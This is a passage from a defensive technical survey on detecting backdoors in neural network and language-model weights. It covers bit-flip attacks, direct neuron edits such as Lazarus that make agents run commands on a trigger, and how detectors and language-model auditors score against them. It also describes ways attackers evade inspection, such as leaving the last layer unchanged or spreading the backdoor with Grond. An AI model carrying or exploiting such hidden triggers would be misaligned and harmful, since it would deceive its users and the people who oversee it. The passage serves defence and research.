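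Sun and colleagues also tried disguising the edits by mixing in vectors from unrelated subjects. For ROME, this moved the true subject from first place in the list of candidates to an average of 17th on one dataset and 30th on the other, and the edits worked almost as well. A defender could still test every candidate that far down the list.

The rank-one edits in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* may reveal their payload in a similar way. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that in 16 of the 17 edits, the column *u* follows the difference between the output weights for "Negative" and "Positive". A defender could therefore recover *u* by subtraction and rank every token by how closely its output weights match *u*. The two labels should appear near opposite ends of the ranking. The row *v* determines which inputs set off the change, so the defender could also run ordinary text and suspected triggers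 through the model to see which produce a strong response.

### Checking weights in memory

All these comparisons use the file on disk, so they can't detect bits that flip in memory after the model has loaded. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep checking a model's integrity after verifying the download.

The program can calculate reference values from the weights in memory right after loading a verified file, then repeat the calculation at intervals. Values calculated from the original file may not match, because many programs convert the weights to another format when loading them. A simple checksum divides the weights into groups, reads each weight's bits as a whole number and adds up the numbers in each group. Flipping one bit changes one of those numbers by a power of two, so the group's sum always changes. This catches single-bit attacks such as OneFlip and SoleFlip,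 and the program can reload only the affected group.

Flips can cancel out if, for example, one raises a number by 64 and another lowers a number in the same group by 64. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker making dozens of flips, as in *TBT*, might be able to arrange it. A cryptographic hash of the weights in memory detects such changes but takes more computation.

Most of the time needed to compute a simple checksum is spent reading the weights. A GPU that reads 2 terabytes a second from its memory can read a 16-gigabyte model in 8 milliseconds, so a check once a minute takes almost none of its time. Generating a token for a single user also requires reading nearly all the weights, so checking before every token would roughly double the amount of data the GPU reads.

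A backdoored agent can write and run a short command within seconds, so a check once a minute may find the flipped bit only after the command has run. The reference values must be stored where the attacker can't change them. Because these values come from the loaded weights, the check can't detect an edit that was already in the file.

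## Inspecting an image classifier's weights without a trusted copy

A defender without a trusted copy can still compare parts of the model with each other. The last layer is a good place to start because each class has its own weights and bias there. Most backdoors favour a single class, so the target class may look different from the rest.

### Why a backdoor tends to mark the last layer

The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer gets each class's logit from a weighted sum of them plus the class's bias. For the backdoor to work, the target class *t* must beat every other class *j* by some margin Δ on a triggered image:

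(*w*ₜ · *f* + *b*ₜ) − (*w*ⱼ · *f* + *b*ⱼ) > Δ

Here *f* is the triggered image's list of features, *w* is a class's list of weights and *b* is its bias. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, base their detector, DFBScanner, on this inequality. They write *f* as the clean image's features, *x*, plus the change δ that the trigger causes:

(*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ) · *x* + (*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ) · δ + (*b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ) > Δ

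When *j* is the correct class, the clean image's features lower the target's logit relative to *j*'s, so the rest of the left side must compensate. Larger target weights or a larger target bias could do this, and both would be visible in the last layer's parameters. A larger δ could also do it, but δ comes from earlier layers. In the toy backdoor, a weight of 2 and an activation of 5 added 10 to the target's logit. A weight of 0.5 and an activation of 20 would also add 10, and the weight might look ordinary.

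Training on poisoned data makes a trace in the last layer more likely. Whenever the model fails to assign a triggered image to the target class, the training step moves that class's weights towards the image's features and raises the class's bias. If the features come from a ReLU, they are never negative, so these steps increase those weights.

Reese and colleagues describe a simple test based on this effect, built by a TrojAI team at UC San Diego. It adds up each class's weights and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the sums. If nine classes have sums ranging from 1 to 2 and the tenth has a sum of 5, the gap is 3 and the range is 4, so Q is 0.75. With ten values, that makes the tenth class a clear outlier.

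A direct edit involves no training, so the target's weights don't increase gradually. The edited model must still satisfy the inequality, but the attacker chooses how it does so.

### How DFBScanner scores a model

Yu and colleagues found that the target class doesn't always have the highest average weight, even after training on poisoned data. In one model the bias stood out instead. In others the average was unremarkable, but the target's weights had an unusually high upper quartile or a long tail of low values. DFBScanner therefore calculates twelve indicators for each class:

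| Aspect of the class | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Spread of its weights | Mean, absolute value of the mean, variance, standard deviation |
| Size of its weights | Average absolute weight, L2 norm (root of the sum of squares), share of "energy" based on squared weights |
| Bias | Bias alone, bias plus the sum of the weights, rescaled bias plus rescaled mean weight |
| Relation to other classes | Average difference in direction from the other classes' weights, a "certainty" score based on the sum of the weights |

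For each indicator, DFBScanner also calculates four measures of how far the class is from the others, such as a z-score. This gives 60 numbers per class, plus two that combine the mean weight with the bias.

DFBScanner then averages a selection of these numbers into one score per class, so a ten-class model gets a list of ten scores. It compares this list with the average list for clean models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. If the similarity is below a threshold, DFBScanner flags the model and identifies the highest-scoring class as the target. It uses no images and doesn't run the model.

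However, the method requires other models. Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds. The most accurate version uses separate settings for each combination of network design and dataset, which a user with a single unusual classifier couldn't easily produce.

A site that hosts many similar models could compare them with each other instead. Yu and colleagues tried this on groups with one to three backdoored models among 11 to 25 clean ones, flagging any model whose scores differed unusually from the rest. Across all trials, they caught 104 of 108 backdoored models and wrongly flagged a clean model in two of 1,146 checks. The method relies on most of the group being clean.

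### Trained backdoors, bit flips and direct edits

DFBScanner's best-known results, a 97.17% true positive rate and a 0.95% false positive rate, come from the smaller of two benchmarks. On the full benchmark, its true positive rate was nearly the same, but its false positive rate was more than four times as high.

| Test | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller benchmark, trained backdoors | 97.17% of 1,200 | 0.95% of 210 |
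| Full benchmark, trained backdoors | 97.22% of 4,320 | 4.19% of 382 |
| Bit flips | 40 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Data-free edit | 64 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

If a site scans 1,000 models and 10 of them have been tampered with, the higher rate means about 41 false alarms instead of 9. That is still fewer than the 96 from the detector in the earlier example. A scan takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

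DFBScanner's detection rate fell below its average in some cases. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it caught 80% of the backdoors in VGG-16 networks and 66% of those in a small convolutional network. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these networks' several fully connected layers, which dilute the backdoor's mark in the last one. On traffic signs, with 43 classes, the rates for the same two designs were 96.5% and 98.6%.

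Nearly all of the 5,124 backdoored models in the study got their backdoors through training. Only 40 were made by flipping bits, using *TBT* and a similar attack called HPT, and all 40 were 8-bit networks for CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues separately tested the edit from *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, which creates a backdoor that runs through one neuron in each layer before the last.

DFBScanner caught every model in both groups. An older test based only on average weights caught 24 of the 40 bit-flipped models. It caught the data-free edit in all 32 ResNet-18 networks but in only one of 32 VGG-16 networks, so the same kind of edit can shift the average weight in one design and not in another.

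For the bit flips, the L2 norm alone separated tampered models from clean ones, but the mean weight did not. This is probably because large changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, whereas both add to a sum of squares.

These are the most encouraging results for a defender who suspects a direct edit, but they come from small tests. There were no false alarms among 20 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they chose the settings for these tests using only trained backdoors. If they chose the indicators after looking at edited models, the perfect scores are weaker evidence of how DFBScanner would do on a new kind of edit.

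### One flipped bit among 5,120 weights

Both bit-flip attacks in that test flipped more than one bit. OneFlip, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, flips a single bit, changing one weight in the last layer of a full-precision classifier. Because it works on a running machine, a checksum of the weights in memory would catch it. But Li and colleagues point out that if the flip happened at the end of training, the backdoor would become part of the saved model. There might then be no clean version to compare it with.

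In one published example, flipping a single bit puts a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The flip changes the exponent of one weight from 123 (01111011) to 127 (01111111). Each step in the exponent doubles the weight, so the flip multiplies it by 2⁴, or 16, from about 0.107 to about 1.707. Accuracy falls from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the backdoor works on every triggered test image. The new weight is not especially large, because much of the backdoor's effect comes from the trigger strongly activating the neuron whose output the weight multiplies.

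Whether 1.707 looks suspicious depends on the other weights. The layer has 512 weights for each of ten classes, or 5,120 in all. Li and colleagues don't give the standard deviation of these weights, so the table below uses three assumed values and assumes that the weights are normally distributed around zero.

| Assumed standard deviation | Distance of the flipped weight from zero | Weights at least that far out expected in a clean layer | Increase in the target class's L2 norm |
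|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 standard deviations | Practically none | 25% |
| 0.3 | 5.7 standard deviations | 0.00007 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 standard deviations | About 3 | 1.1% |

At 0.1, any sensible outlier test would find the flipped weight. Detection starts to fail around 0.46, where a clean layer would have about one weight as extreme. At 0.5, a clean layer would have about three, and the flipped weight would be hard to distinguish from them.

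A spread that wide is unlikely here. Li and colleagues say that weights usually lie between about −1 and 1, and 5,120 normally distributed weights would roughly fill that range if their standard deviation were 0.27. A weight of 1.707 would then be more than six standard deviations from the mean. OneFlip always produces a weight between 1 and 2, so listing the last-layer weights above 1 would be a useful first check. Extreme weights can be more common in real networks than a normal distribution predicts, so the defender should base the cut-off on clean models of the same design, if any are available.

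The last column of the table shows that checking class summaries isn't enough. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the flipped weight is easy to spot, but the target class's L2 norm increases by only 3.1%, about as much as the norms of ten such classes vary by chance. The average weight is even less sensitive. It changes by 0.003, which is less than its normal variation between classes even when the standard deviation is only 0.1. A defender should therefore check individual weights as well as the class summaries that DFBScanner uses.

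Li and colleagues discuss trigger reconstruction, retraining and input filtering as defences, but didn't test any form of weight inspection. Another attack that Yu and colleagues didn't test is SoleFlip, the single-bit attack on quantised models from *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025). A fixed limit on weight size would not catch it, though the changed weight could still be unusual for its layer.

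### Detectors trained on other models

A defender can train a second model, called a meta-classifier, to tell tampered models from clean ones, rather than deciding in advance what a backdoor should look like. MNTD (2021) is an early meta-classifier.

Several TrojAI teams trained detectors of this kind on weights. One approach was to summarise each layer with simple statistics, such as extremes, average and norms, and give these to a standard classifier. According to Reese and colleagues, this reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in one round on malware detectors. For a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models got larger.

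Linear weight analysis can work well without a reference model. It selects the 25 weight arrays that best separate clean from tampered models, then the 1,000 most useful individual weights within them. A logistic regression multiplies each selected weight by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of tampering. The full version first subtracts a reference model's weights. On one round of image classifiers, the method had an AUROC of 0.99 with this step and 0.97 without it.

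That performance didn't carry over reliably to other tasks. Linear weight analysis scored 0.96 on one round of object detectors but 0.52, barely better than guessing, on another, where the best competing detector scored 0.93.

Another problem is that the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Rearranging them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's outputs. Two networks trained from different random starting points can therefore have similar neurons in different positions, so the 500th weight in one has no particular relation to the 500th in the other.

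The TrojAI researchers dealt with this by sorting the weights in each array by size, so the detector always compares the largest with the largest. On networks trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 1.0 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign model. But sorting also discards each weight's position. For ResNets in the image classification round, where models typically started from the same pretrained weights, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80.

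### Whether these detectors would catch a direct edit

A meta-classifier learns any difference that separates its clean training models from its tampered ones. If all the tampered models come from poisoned training, it may learn to recognise that kind of training, which can affect weights throughout the network. A sparse edit to a clean model leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, so most signs of poisoned training would be missing.

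Linear weight analysis can miss small edits because it examines only 1,000 of the about 11 million weights in a ResNet-18. Those weights were chosen because they were informative about the models in the detector's training set. Without sorting, the detector cannot detect an edit to any other weight. Sorting could help with an edit like OneFlip's, since a weight that becomes the largest in its layer always moves to the same end of the list. The detector would still need to have learned that an unusual value there is a sign of tampering.

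The TrojAI experiments include some evidence that detection transfers between triggers. On small networks trained to recognise clothing, a detector using sorted weights reached an AUROC of up to 0.99 when trained on one trigger and tested on another. When Yu and colleagues tuned DFBScanner on a random half of their attacks, its true positive rate on the full benchmark fell by no more than three percentage points on any dataset. In both experiments, however, the new backdoors were also created by training. DFBScanner's results on bit flips and the data-free edit are more relevant to direct edits, but they are hard to interpret because its settings are uncertain.

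An attacker can evade any detector that reads only the last layer by leaving that layer unchanged. When Yu and colleagues kept a clean model's last layer fixed and trained a backdoor into the earlier layers, DFBScanner's true positive rate fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The first figure is not far above its false positive rate of 6.06% in that test. Keeping the last layer fixed also lowered the attack's success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and the model's clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. Yu and colleagues suggest also inspecting earlier layers.

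Hong and colleagues tested whether looking for outliers in each layer's weights would reveal their edits. They took an edited network in which they had changed an especially large share of the weights, plotted the weights of each layer, and compared the shape with a normal distribution. The layers looked normal, as expected, because the attack keeps every changed weight within the layer's existing range.

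Passing this test is not strong evidence of stealth, because a network backdoored through poisoned data also passed. DFBScanner catches most backdoors of that kind by comparing the weights for different classes, whereas Hong and colleagues pooled all the weights in a layer. Their attack increases the weights from its chosen neurons to the target class, and a comparison between classes could reveal this kind of change.

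Whether the edit stands out in the target's L2 norm would depend on how large the changed weights are. Suppose the last layer has 256 inputs and ten classes, and the attacker changes 13 of the target's weights, about 5%. If all 13 become as large as the largest weight expected in the layer, the norm increases by about 26%, far more than chance would explain. If they become half that large, it increases by about 5%, close to the normal variation between classes. Yu and colleagues didn't test these edits, so it's unclear which case is closer to the real attack.

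Neurons in earlier layers can also reveal a backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. Many of the attacks use nearly invisible triggers, or make triggered images produce features similar to those of clean images. But the backdoors still depended on a few prominent neurons, and defences that examine or change the parameters could often disable the backdoors.

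Most of those defences repair the model using clean data, but one, called CLP, needs only the weights. For each channel (the output of one convolutional filter), CLP calculates an upper limit on how sensitive the output can be to changes in the input. It then removes the channels with unusually high limits. The same calculation could help a defender find suspicious filters in layers that DFBScanner doesn't check.

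Xu and colleagues then built an attack, Grond, that avoids relying on prominent neurons. During training, it repeatedly finds the neurons the backdoor depends on most and limits their role, which spreads the backdoor across the network. Grond withstood the defences better than all 12 earlier attacks, and adding the same step to most of the common attacks also made them harder to remove. Prominent neurons are common in backdoored models, but a backdoor can work without them.

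Grond's result doesn't apply directly to sparse edits. Grond needs control over training and changes weights throughout the network, whereas a sparse edit has to produce its whole effect through a few weights or neurons. The affected neurons are more likely to stand out, though they may be in a layer that the defender hasn't checked.

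## Inspecting a language model's weights without a trusted copy

Comparing the weights of different classes is much less useful in a language model. The output layer has tens or hundreds of thousands of rows of weights, one for each token, and a payload made of several tokens has no single target class. Most of the published edits also leave that layer unchanged. A defender can instead compare the neurons within a feed-forward layer. Each layer has thousands of neurons, all shaped by the same training, so a few rewritten ones may stand out.

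Zeng and colleagues built a detector on this idea and tested it on their own attack, Lazarus, which rewrites a few dormant neurons in the last block. They also had two language models audit the same files.

### Why an edited neuron needs large weights

The three lists of weights that Lazarus rewrites in each neuron are called gate, up and down. If *h* is the list of numbers entering the layer, they determine the neuron's activation and its contribution to the model's running result:

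activation = silu(gate · *h*) × (up · *h*)

contribution = activation × down

The function silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

The calculated version of Lazarus gives each edited neuron identical gate and up weights, so its two scores always match:

| Input | Both scores | Activation | Activation with weights twice as large |
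|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Ordinary | −5 | 0.17 | 0.005 |

Larger weights make the neuron both stronger on triggered inputs and quieter on ordinary ones, but they also give a defender something to measure.

The three lists can't all be small. The silu function never makes a score larger, and multiplying two lists together never gives more than the product of their norms, so

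norm of contribution ≤ ‖gate‖ × ‖up‖ × ‖down‖ × ‖*h*‖²

The model normalises *h* before it enters the layer, which limits how much its norm can vary. If *h* has a norm of 60 and the neuron's contribution needs a norm of 360 to override the model's usual choice of token, the product of the three weight norms must be at least 0.1.

Zeng and colleagues prove a similar result for longer payloads. When there is exactly one edited neuron per payload token, every edited neuron's product is at least a minimum that depends on how strong and how distinct the neurons' contributions are. A threshold below that minimum would flag every edited neuron, but might also flag clean ones. With more edited neurons than tokens, the proof gives a minimum only for the largest product, and that minimum falls as the number of edited neurons rises. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to their detector, which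 compares each neuron with the rest of its layer instead of using a fixed threshold.

### Five measurements

The detector reduces the last feed-forward layer to five numbers.

| Measurement | Neurons examined | What it measures | Why the edit may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | The one with the largest down norm | Cosine similarity between its gate and up weights | The calculated edit makes them identical |
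| Token alignment | The one with the largest down norm | Best match between its down weights and any token's output weights | The neuron promotes one payload token |
| Write magnitude | The one with the largest down norm | How unusual that norm is for the layer | The contribution must override other tokens |
| Three-projection sum | All, keeping the most extreme | Product of the three norms, on a log scale, compared with the layer's median | A strong contribution needs a large product |
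| Rank agreement | All, keeping the most extreme | How close the neuron is to the top or bottom of the layer in each norm | The edit rewrites all three lists |

The first three follow from the way Lazarus works. A language model that had information about the attack's code suggested the other two.

Identical gate and up weights have a cosine similarity of 1, while the similarity between two unrelated lists of 4,096 random numbers is usually between −0.03 and 0.03. The refined version of Lazarus adjusts the calculated weights, so they may no longer be identical, but even a modest similarity could stand out from chance.

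Token alignment has a higher chance level because it takes the best match among all tokens. With 150,000 tokens, a random list would have a best match of about 0.07. Ordinary neurons in the last layer can also promote particular tokens, so some clean neurons will score well above that.

Rank agreement ranks the layer's *N* neurons by each of the three norms. A neuron that is *m*th from the nearer end of a ranking gets ln *N* − ln *m* points, and its score is the total from all three rankings. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, one at the top of all three rankings scores 28, and one in the middle of all three scores 2. If the rankings were unrelated, the highest score in a clean layer would be about 16. They probably are related, since a neuron that training hardly used could have small weights in all three lists. Such neurons would raise the scores of clean models and may explain why this measurement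 gives many false alarms.

All size measurements are relative to the same layer because weights vary greatly between models. Tanveer counted the rows in which at least 80% of the weights were smaller than 0.01. These made up about 37.5% of the rows in Gemma-2 and about 0.009% in Phi-4-mini, so a fixed limit that suits one model would not work for the other.

### What the detector caught

Zeng and colleagues fitted and tested their detector on 103 unedited public models, including the three they had attacked, and 114 edited ones. For each combination of the three base models and two types of trigger, they made one calculated edit and 18 refined edits with different optimisation settings. They randomly split the models into 151 for fitting and 66 for testing, with similar proportions of edited and clean models in each set. The detector used logistic regression to weight each measurement and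 flagged any model with an estimated probability of tampering of at least 50%.

With all five measurements, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited test models and 3 of the 31 clean ones.

| Measurements used | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 4 of 31 (12.9%) | 0.895 |
| Token alignment | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 0.940 |
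| Write magnitude | 25 of 35 (71.4%) | 5 of 31 (16.1%) | 0.865 |
| The three above | 28 of 35 (80.0%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 0.974 |
| Three-projection sum | 29 of 35 (82.9%) | 14 of 31 (45.2%) | 0.762 |
| Rank agreement | 30 of 35 (85.7%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) | 0.780 |
| The two above | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) | 0.872 |
| All five | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 0.982 |

Token alignment is the best single measurement. The two measurements the language model suggested give many false alarms on their own, but adding them to the other three raised the number of edited models caught from 28 to 32 without flagging any more clean ones. A gain of four could be luck in such a small test.

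A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms. The published figures imply that a threshold just above the highest score of any clean test model would have caught at least 21 of the 35 edited models. But choosing the threshold from the test models' own scores makes the detector look better than it is. Even zero false alarms among 31 clean models would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%.

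### How far the result carries

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 77% to 98% for the share of edited models caught and from 2% to 26% for the share of clean models flagged.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the 35 edited test models as independent. All 114 edited models come from six combinations of base model and trigger. Within each combination, the 18 refined edits change the same few neurons to produce the same payload and differ only in their optimisation settings. A random split puts about 13 models from each combination in the fitting set and 6 in the test set, so nearly every edited test model was very similar to some of the models used for fitting.

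The choice of clean models is another problem, because all 114 edited models come from the three base models but only three of the clean ones do. A detector that only recognised those base models would classify 114 of these 117 models correctly. The five measurements describe the whole layer, so they could partly reveal which base model it came from. The published totals don't show how the three clean originals scored. A much better test would fit the detector on edits to two base models, then try it on edits to the third and on its clean original.

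The detector hasn't been tested on other families of edits, or on Zeng and colleagues' 60-neuron edit for several agent programs, which isn't among the 114 models. Of the other published edits, the detector seems most likely to catch the single-neuron edit in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. It would probably miss the rank-one edits, and it doesn't examine the parts of the model that the Phi-2 and ROME-style edits change.

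A defender could apply the same measurements to every layer, but each extra layer adds another chance of a false alarm. Nemotron-Terminal-8B has 36 layers. If each had an independent 9.7% chance of a false alarm, the detector would flag 97% of clean 36-layer models. The defender would have to set a much stricter threshold, and the detector would then miss more edits.

Detection is easier when a modification arrives in a separate file, as a LoRA adapter does, because a defender can inspect the change without a copy of the base model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices, describing how the adapter's change to the matrix divides into rank-one pieces. A logistic regression on these 20 numbers classified every unseen adapter correctly for three families of models.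 But according to Khilar, the method needs hundreds of clean and poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a study of adapter detection in which the AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. In an edited full model, the change isn't separate from the original weights, so perfect accuracy on adapters is little evidence that the method would detect sparse edits.

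### Audits by language models

Zeng and colleagues also gave each of the 217 models to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two leading language models working as agents. Each audit was a new session of up to two hours. The auditor received one complete model and could examine its weights and run it, but had no reference weights, attack code, trigger, payload or hint about where to look. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

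| Auditor | Models audited | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

The last column includes four audits that failed.

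A "tampered" verdict from either auditor was strong evidence that a model had been edited. GPT-6 Astra gave that verdict 75 times as often for edited models as for clean ones, and Opus 5.5 gave it 29 times as often. For the five-measurement detector, the ratio is about 9. Both auditors' ratios are very uncertain because they depend on only one or two false alarms. The edited models are the same 114 closely related ones, but each session covered only one model, so an auditor couldn't learn from other sessions to associate a base model with tampering.

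The auditors were much less useful for identifying clean models. GPT-6 Astra never judged a model clean. Opus 5.5 judged most of the clean models clean, but also 41% of the edited ones, so its "clean" verdict cuts the odds of tampering by only a little more than half. "No decision" from GPT-6 Astra is slightly better evidence that a model is clean, since it cuts the odds by almost three quarters.

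A hint in the instructions can distort an audit. In an earlier trial, two sessions of Claude Opus 5 examined an edited Nemotron model and its clean original, with instructions that included an example that happened to name one of the edited neurons. The session with the edited model found all seven neurons and recovered the payload. The session with the clean model also reported tampering, because it mistook an attention sink for evidence of an edit. Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in the text, that draw a large share of a model's attention, and they are common in clean models.

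Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by AI agents. In this test, the agents identified most of the edits, but GPT-6 Astra missed 27% and Opus 5.5 missed 44%.

Auditors may do much better when they can compare models. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model examined pairs of retrained models, one backdoored and one clean. The language model identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it judged models one at a time.

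In the main study, Bulut gave a language model a one-page summary of how each suspect model differed from its trusted base and which of those differences were common in clean retrained models. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the lines that revealed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47. A short script that read the full page did almost as well as the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant. All these backdoors came from retraining small models, so the results may not carry over to direct edits.

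### A scanner that cleared no models

When there is no trusted copy, Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, skips its weight comparison and tests the suspect model's behaviour. It first tries rare, special and added tokens as possible triggers and looks for unusual outputs and activations. It then puts the most suspicious tokens into chat prompts and searches the model's replies for requests to run a program, download something or access a file, without carrying them out. It labels the model "backdoored" if it finds a serious request, "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds none.

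In a test on 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five tampered ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label gives a defender little help. Rare and special tokens often cause unusual activations in clean models, and the scanner treats those as weak evidence of a backdoor.

The "backdoored" verdict is more useful because it comes with evidence a person can check. In an edited Phi-4-mini, one tag token produced a request to open Notepad. In an edited Llama 3.1, the scanner found six tokens that each produced a request to open the calculator. Scans took between 7 seconds and about two and a half minutes.

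The test is weak evidence of how often the scanner would succeed on new models. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on the same models, after an earlier version raised false alarms over harmless text such as a tutorial on base64, a common way of encoding data. Some of the five tampered models were also variants of the same Llama model. Even if all 22 models had been independent and new to the scanner, detecting four out of five tampered models would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, and the false alarm rate could be as high as 16%.

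The scanner gives its strongest verdict only when the payload looks like an action, so it rated a GPT-2 model with a ROME-style edit and a harmless text payload only "suspicious". It also has to try the right trigger, and some of the Lazarus edits respond to ordinary text, such as "django" or "This task is for Livia.", which a search through rare and special tokens would probably miss.

### False alarms, and what a second check must achieve

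The earlier false-alarm example assumed that 1 in 100 models had been edited, but tampering may be much rarer. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen no attackers using Lazarus. If 1 in 1,000 models has been edited and the detector's measured rates hold, the detector will catch an average of 0.91 tampered models per 1,000 scanned and flag about 97 clean ones, or about 106 false alarms for every tampered model caught.

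| Share of models tampered with | False alarms per real find | Chance that a flagged model is tampered | Chance that an unflagged model is tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 51% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 106 | 0.9% | 0.01% |

Given the confidence intervals, the figure of 106 could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 300. The detector is much more useful to someone who already has a specific reason to suspect tampering. If the chance of tampering is already one in ten, a flag raises it to about one in two.

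If one in 1,000 models has been tampered with, the defender needs a second, far more selective check. Suppose it catches 90% of the tampered models passed on to it. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it can flag at most about 0.85% of the clean models it receives. For nine out of ten to be correct, the limit is about 0.09%.

Those limits apply to clean models that the first detector has already flagged. These models have unusual neurons, so a second check that also looks for unusual neurons is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Confirming that the second check's false-alarm rate is below 0.85% would take about 350 of these models with no false alarms, and a researcher would have to scan about 3,600 clean models to find that many.

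GPT-6 Astra could serve as the second check. If a site screened 10,000 models, 10 of which had been tampered with, the detector would flag about 9 of those 10 and 967 clean models. GPT-6 Astra would then flag about 7 of the tampered models and 9 of the clean ones, provided its errors were unrelated to the detector's. People could investigate that many models, although the audits could take nearly 2,000 hours of running time. However, GPT-6 Astra's one false alarm in 103 clean models is also compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would leave about 50 clean models to investigate.

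A defender might also be able to read the payload from the flagged neurons. Each Lazarus neuron promotes one token, so the token that best matches a flagged neuron in the token alignment measurement may be the one it promotes. If the matches for several suspicious neurons spell out a download command, tampering is a far better explanation than chance. Nobody has measured how often this would work on the refined edits, or how often a clean model would produce something that looks like a command.

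A comparison with the original weights is the most reliable second check. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, as saying that reliable detection requires this comparison. A site that can't trace the origins of 1,000 models may still be able to trace the 100 or so that the detector flags, by asking each publisher which base model it used and getting that model from its original source.

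## Searching for the trigger and testing behaviour

A defender can also look for a backdoor by running the model, either by giving it ordinary tests or by searching for an input that activates the backdoor. A working trigger is much stronger evidence of tampering than an unusual neuron, but it can be very hard to find.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the edit

A benchmark can reveal a backdoor if a test question contains the trigger, or if the edit has damaged the model enough to lower its score. A test question is very unlikely to contain the trigger, and the better edits do little damage. Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen3.6-27B with two Lazarus-edited versions on Terminal-Bench and on AIME, a maths competition for US school students. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, and each model tried every problem eight times.

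| Test | Original | Edited, trigger in the user's request | Edited, trigger later in the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, correct answers out of 240 | 148 (61.7%) | 138 (57.5%) | 145 (60.4%) |
| AIME 2025, problems solved at least once out of 30 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| AIME 2026, correct answers out of 240 | 158 (65.8%) | 157 (65.4%) | 158 (65.8%) |
| AIME 2026, problems solved at least once out of 30 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
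| Terminal-Bench, tasks solved out of 88 | 41 (46.6%) | 37 (42.0%) | 37 (42.0%) |

Neither edited version scored higher than the original on any row, so there may be a small real loss. But a tester would need about 1,900 tasks, not 88, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 4.5 points. Even a confirmed drop wouldn't show that the model has a backdoor, because quantising or retraining a model can also lower its scores. And anyone who can run the original has a trusted copy, so they could compare the weights instead, which would be quicker and more conclusive.

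A drop in score can also mislead readers about what has changed. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, the edited SmolLM3 models lost 2.4 points on school maths problems, one of the larger losses in the paper. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that in 208 of the 260 answers that went from right to wrong, the model still reached the correct number and only left out the marker that the test requires before it.

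Comparing next-token probabilities is more sensitive than comparing scores, but it also needs the original model. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited Phi-2 had an average KL divergence from the original of 0.000015, and the worst prompt averaged 0.000044. Tanveer retrained GPT-2 twice on the same text with different random seeds, and the two copies differed by 0.057, about 3,800 times the Phi-2 average. A threshold low enough to catch the Phi-2 edit would probably also flag almost any harmless retraining. KL divergence does easily detect clumsier edits, such as those to GPT-2 (0.93) and Phi-4-mini (4.68).

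### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

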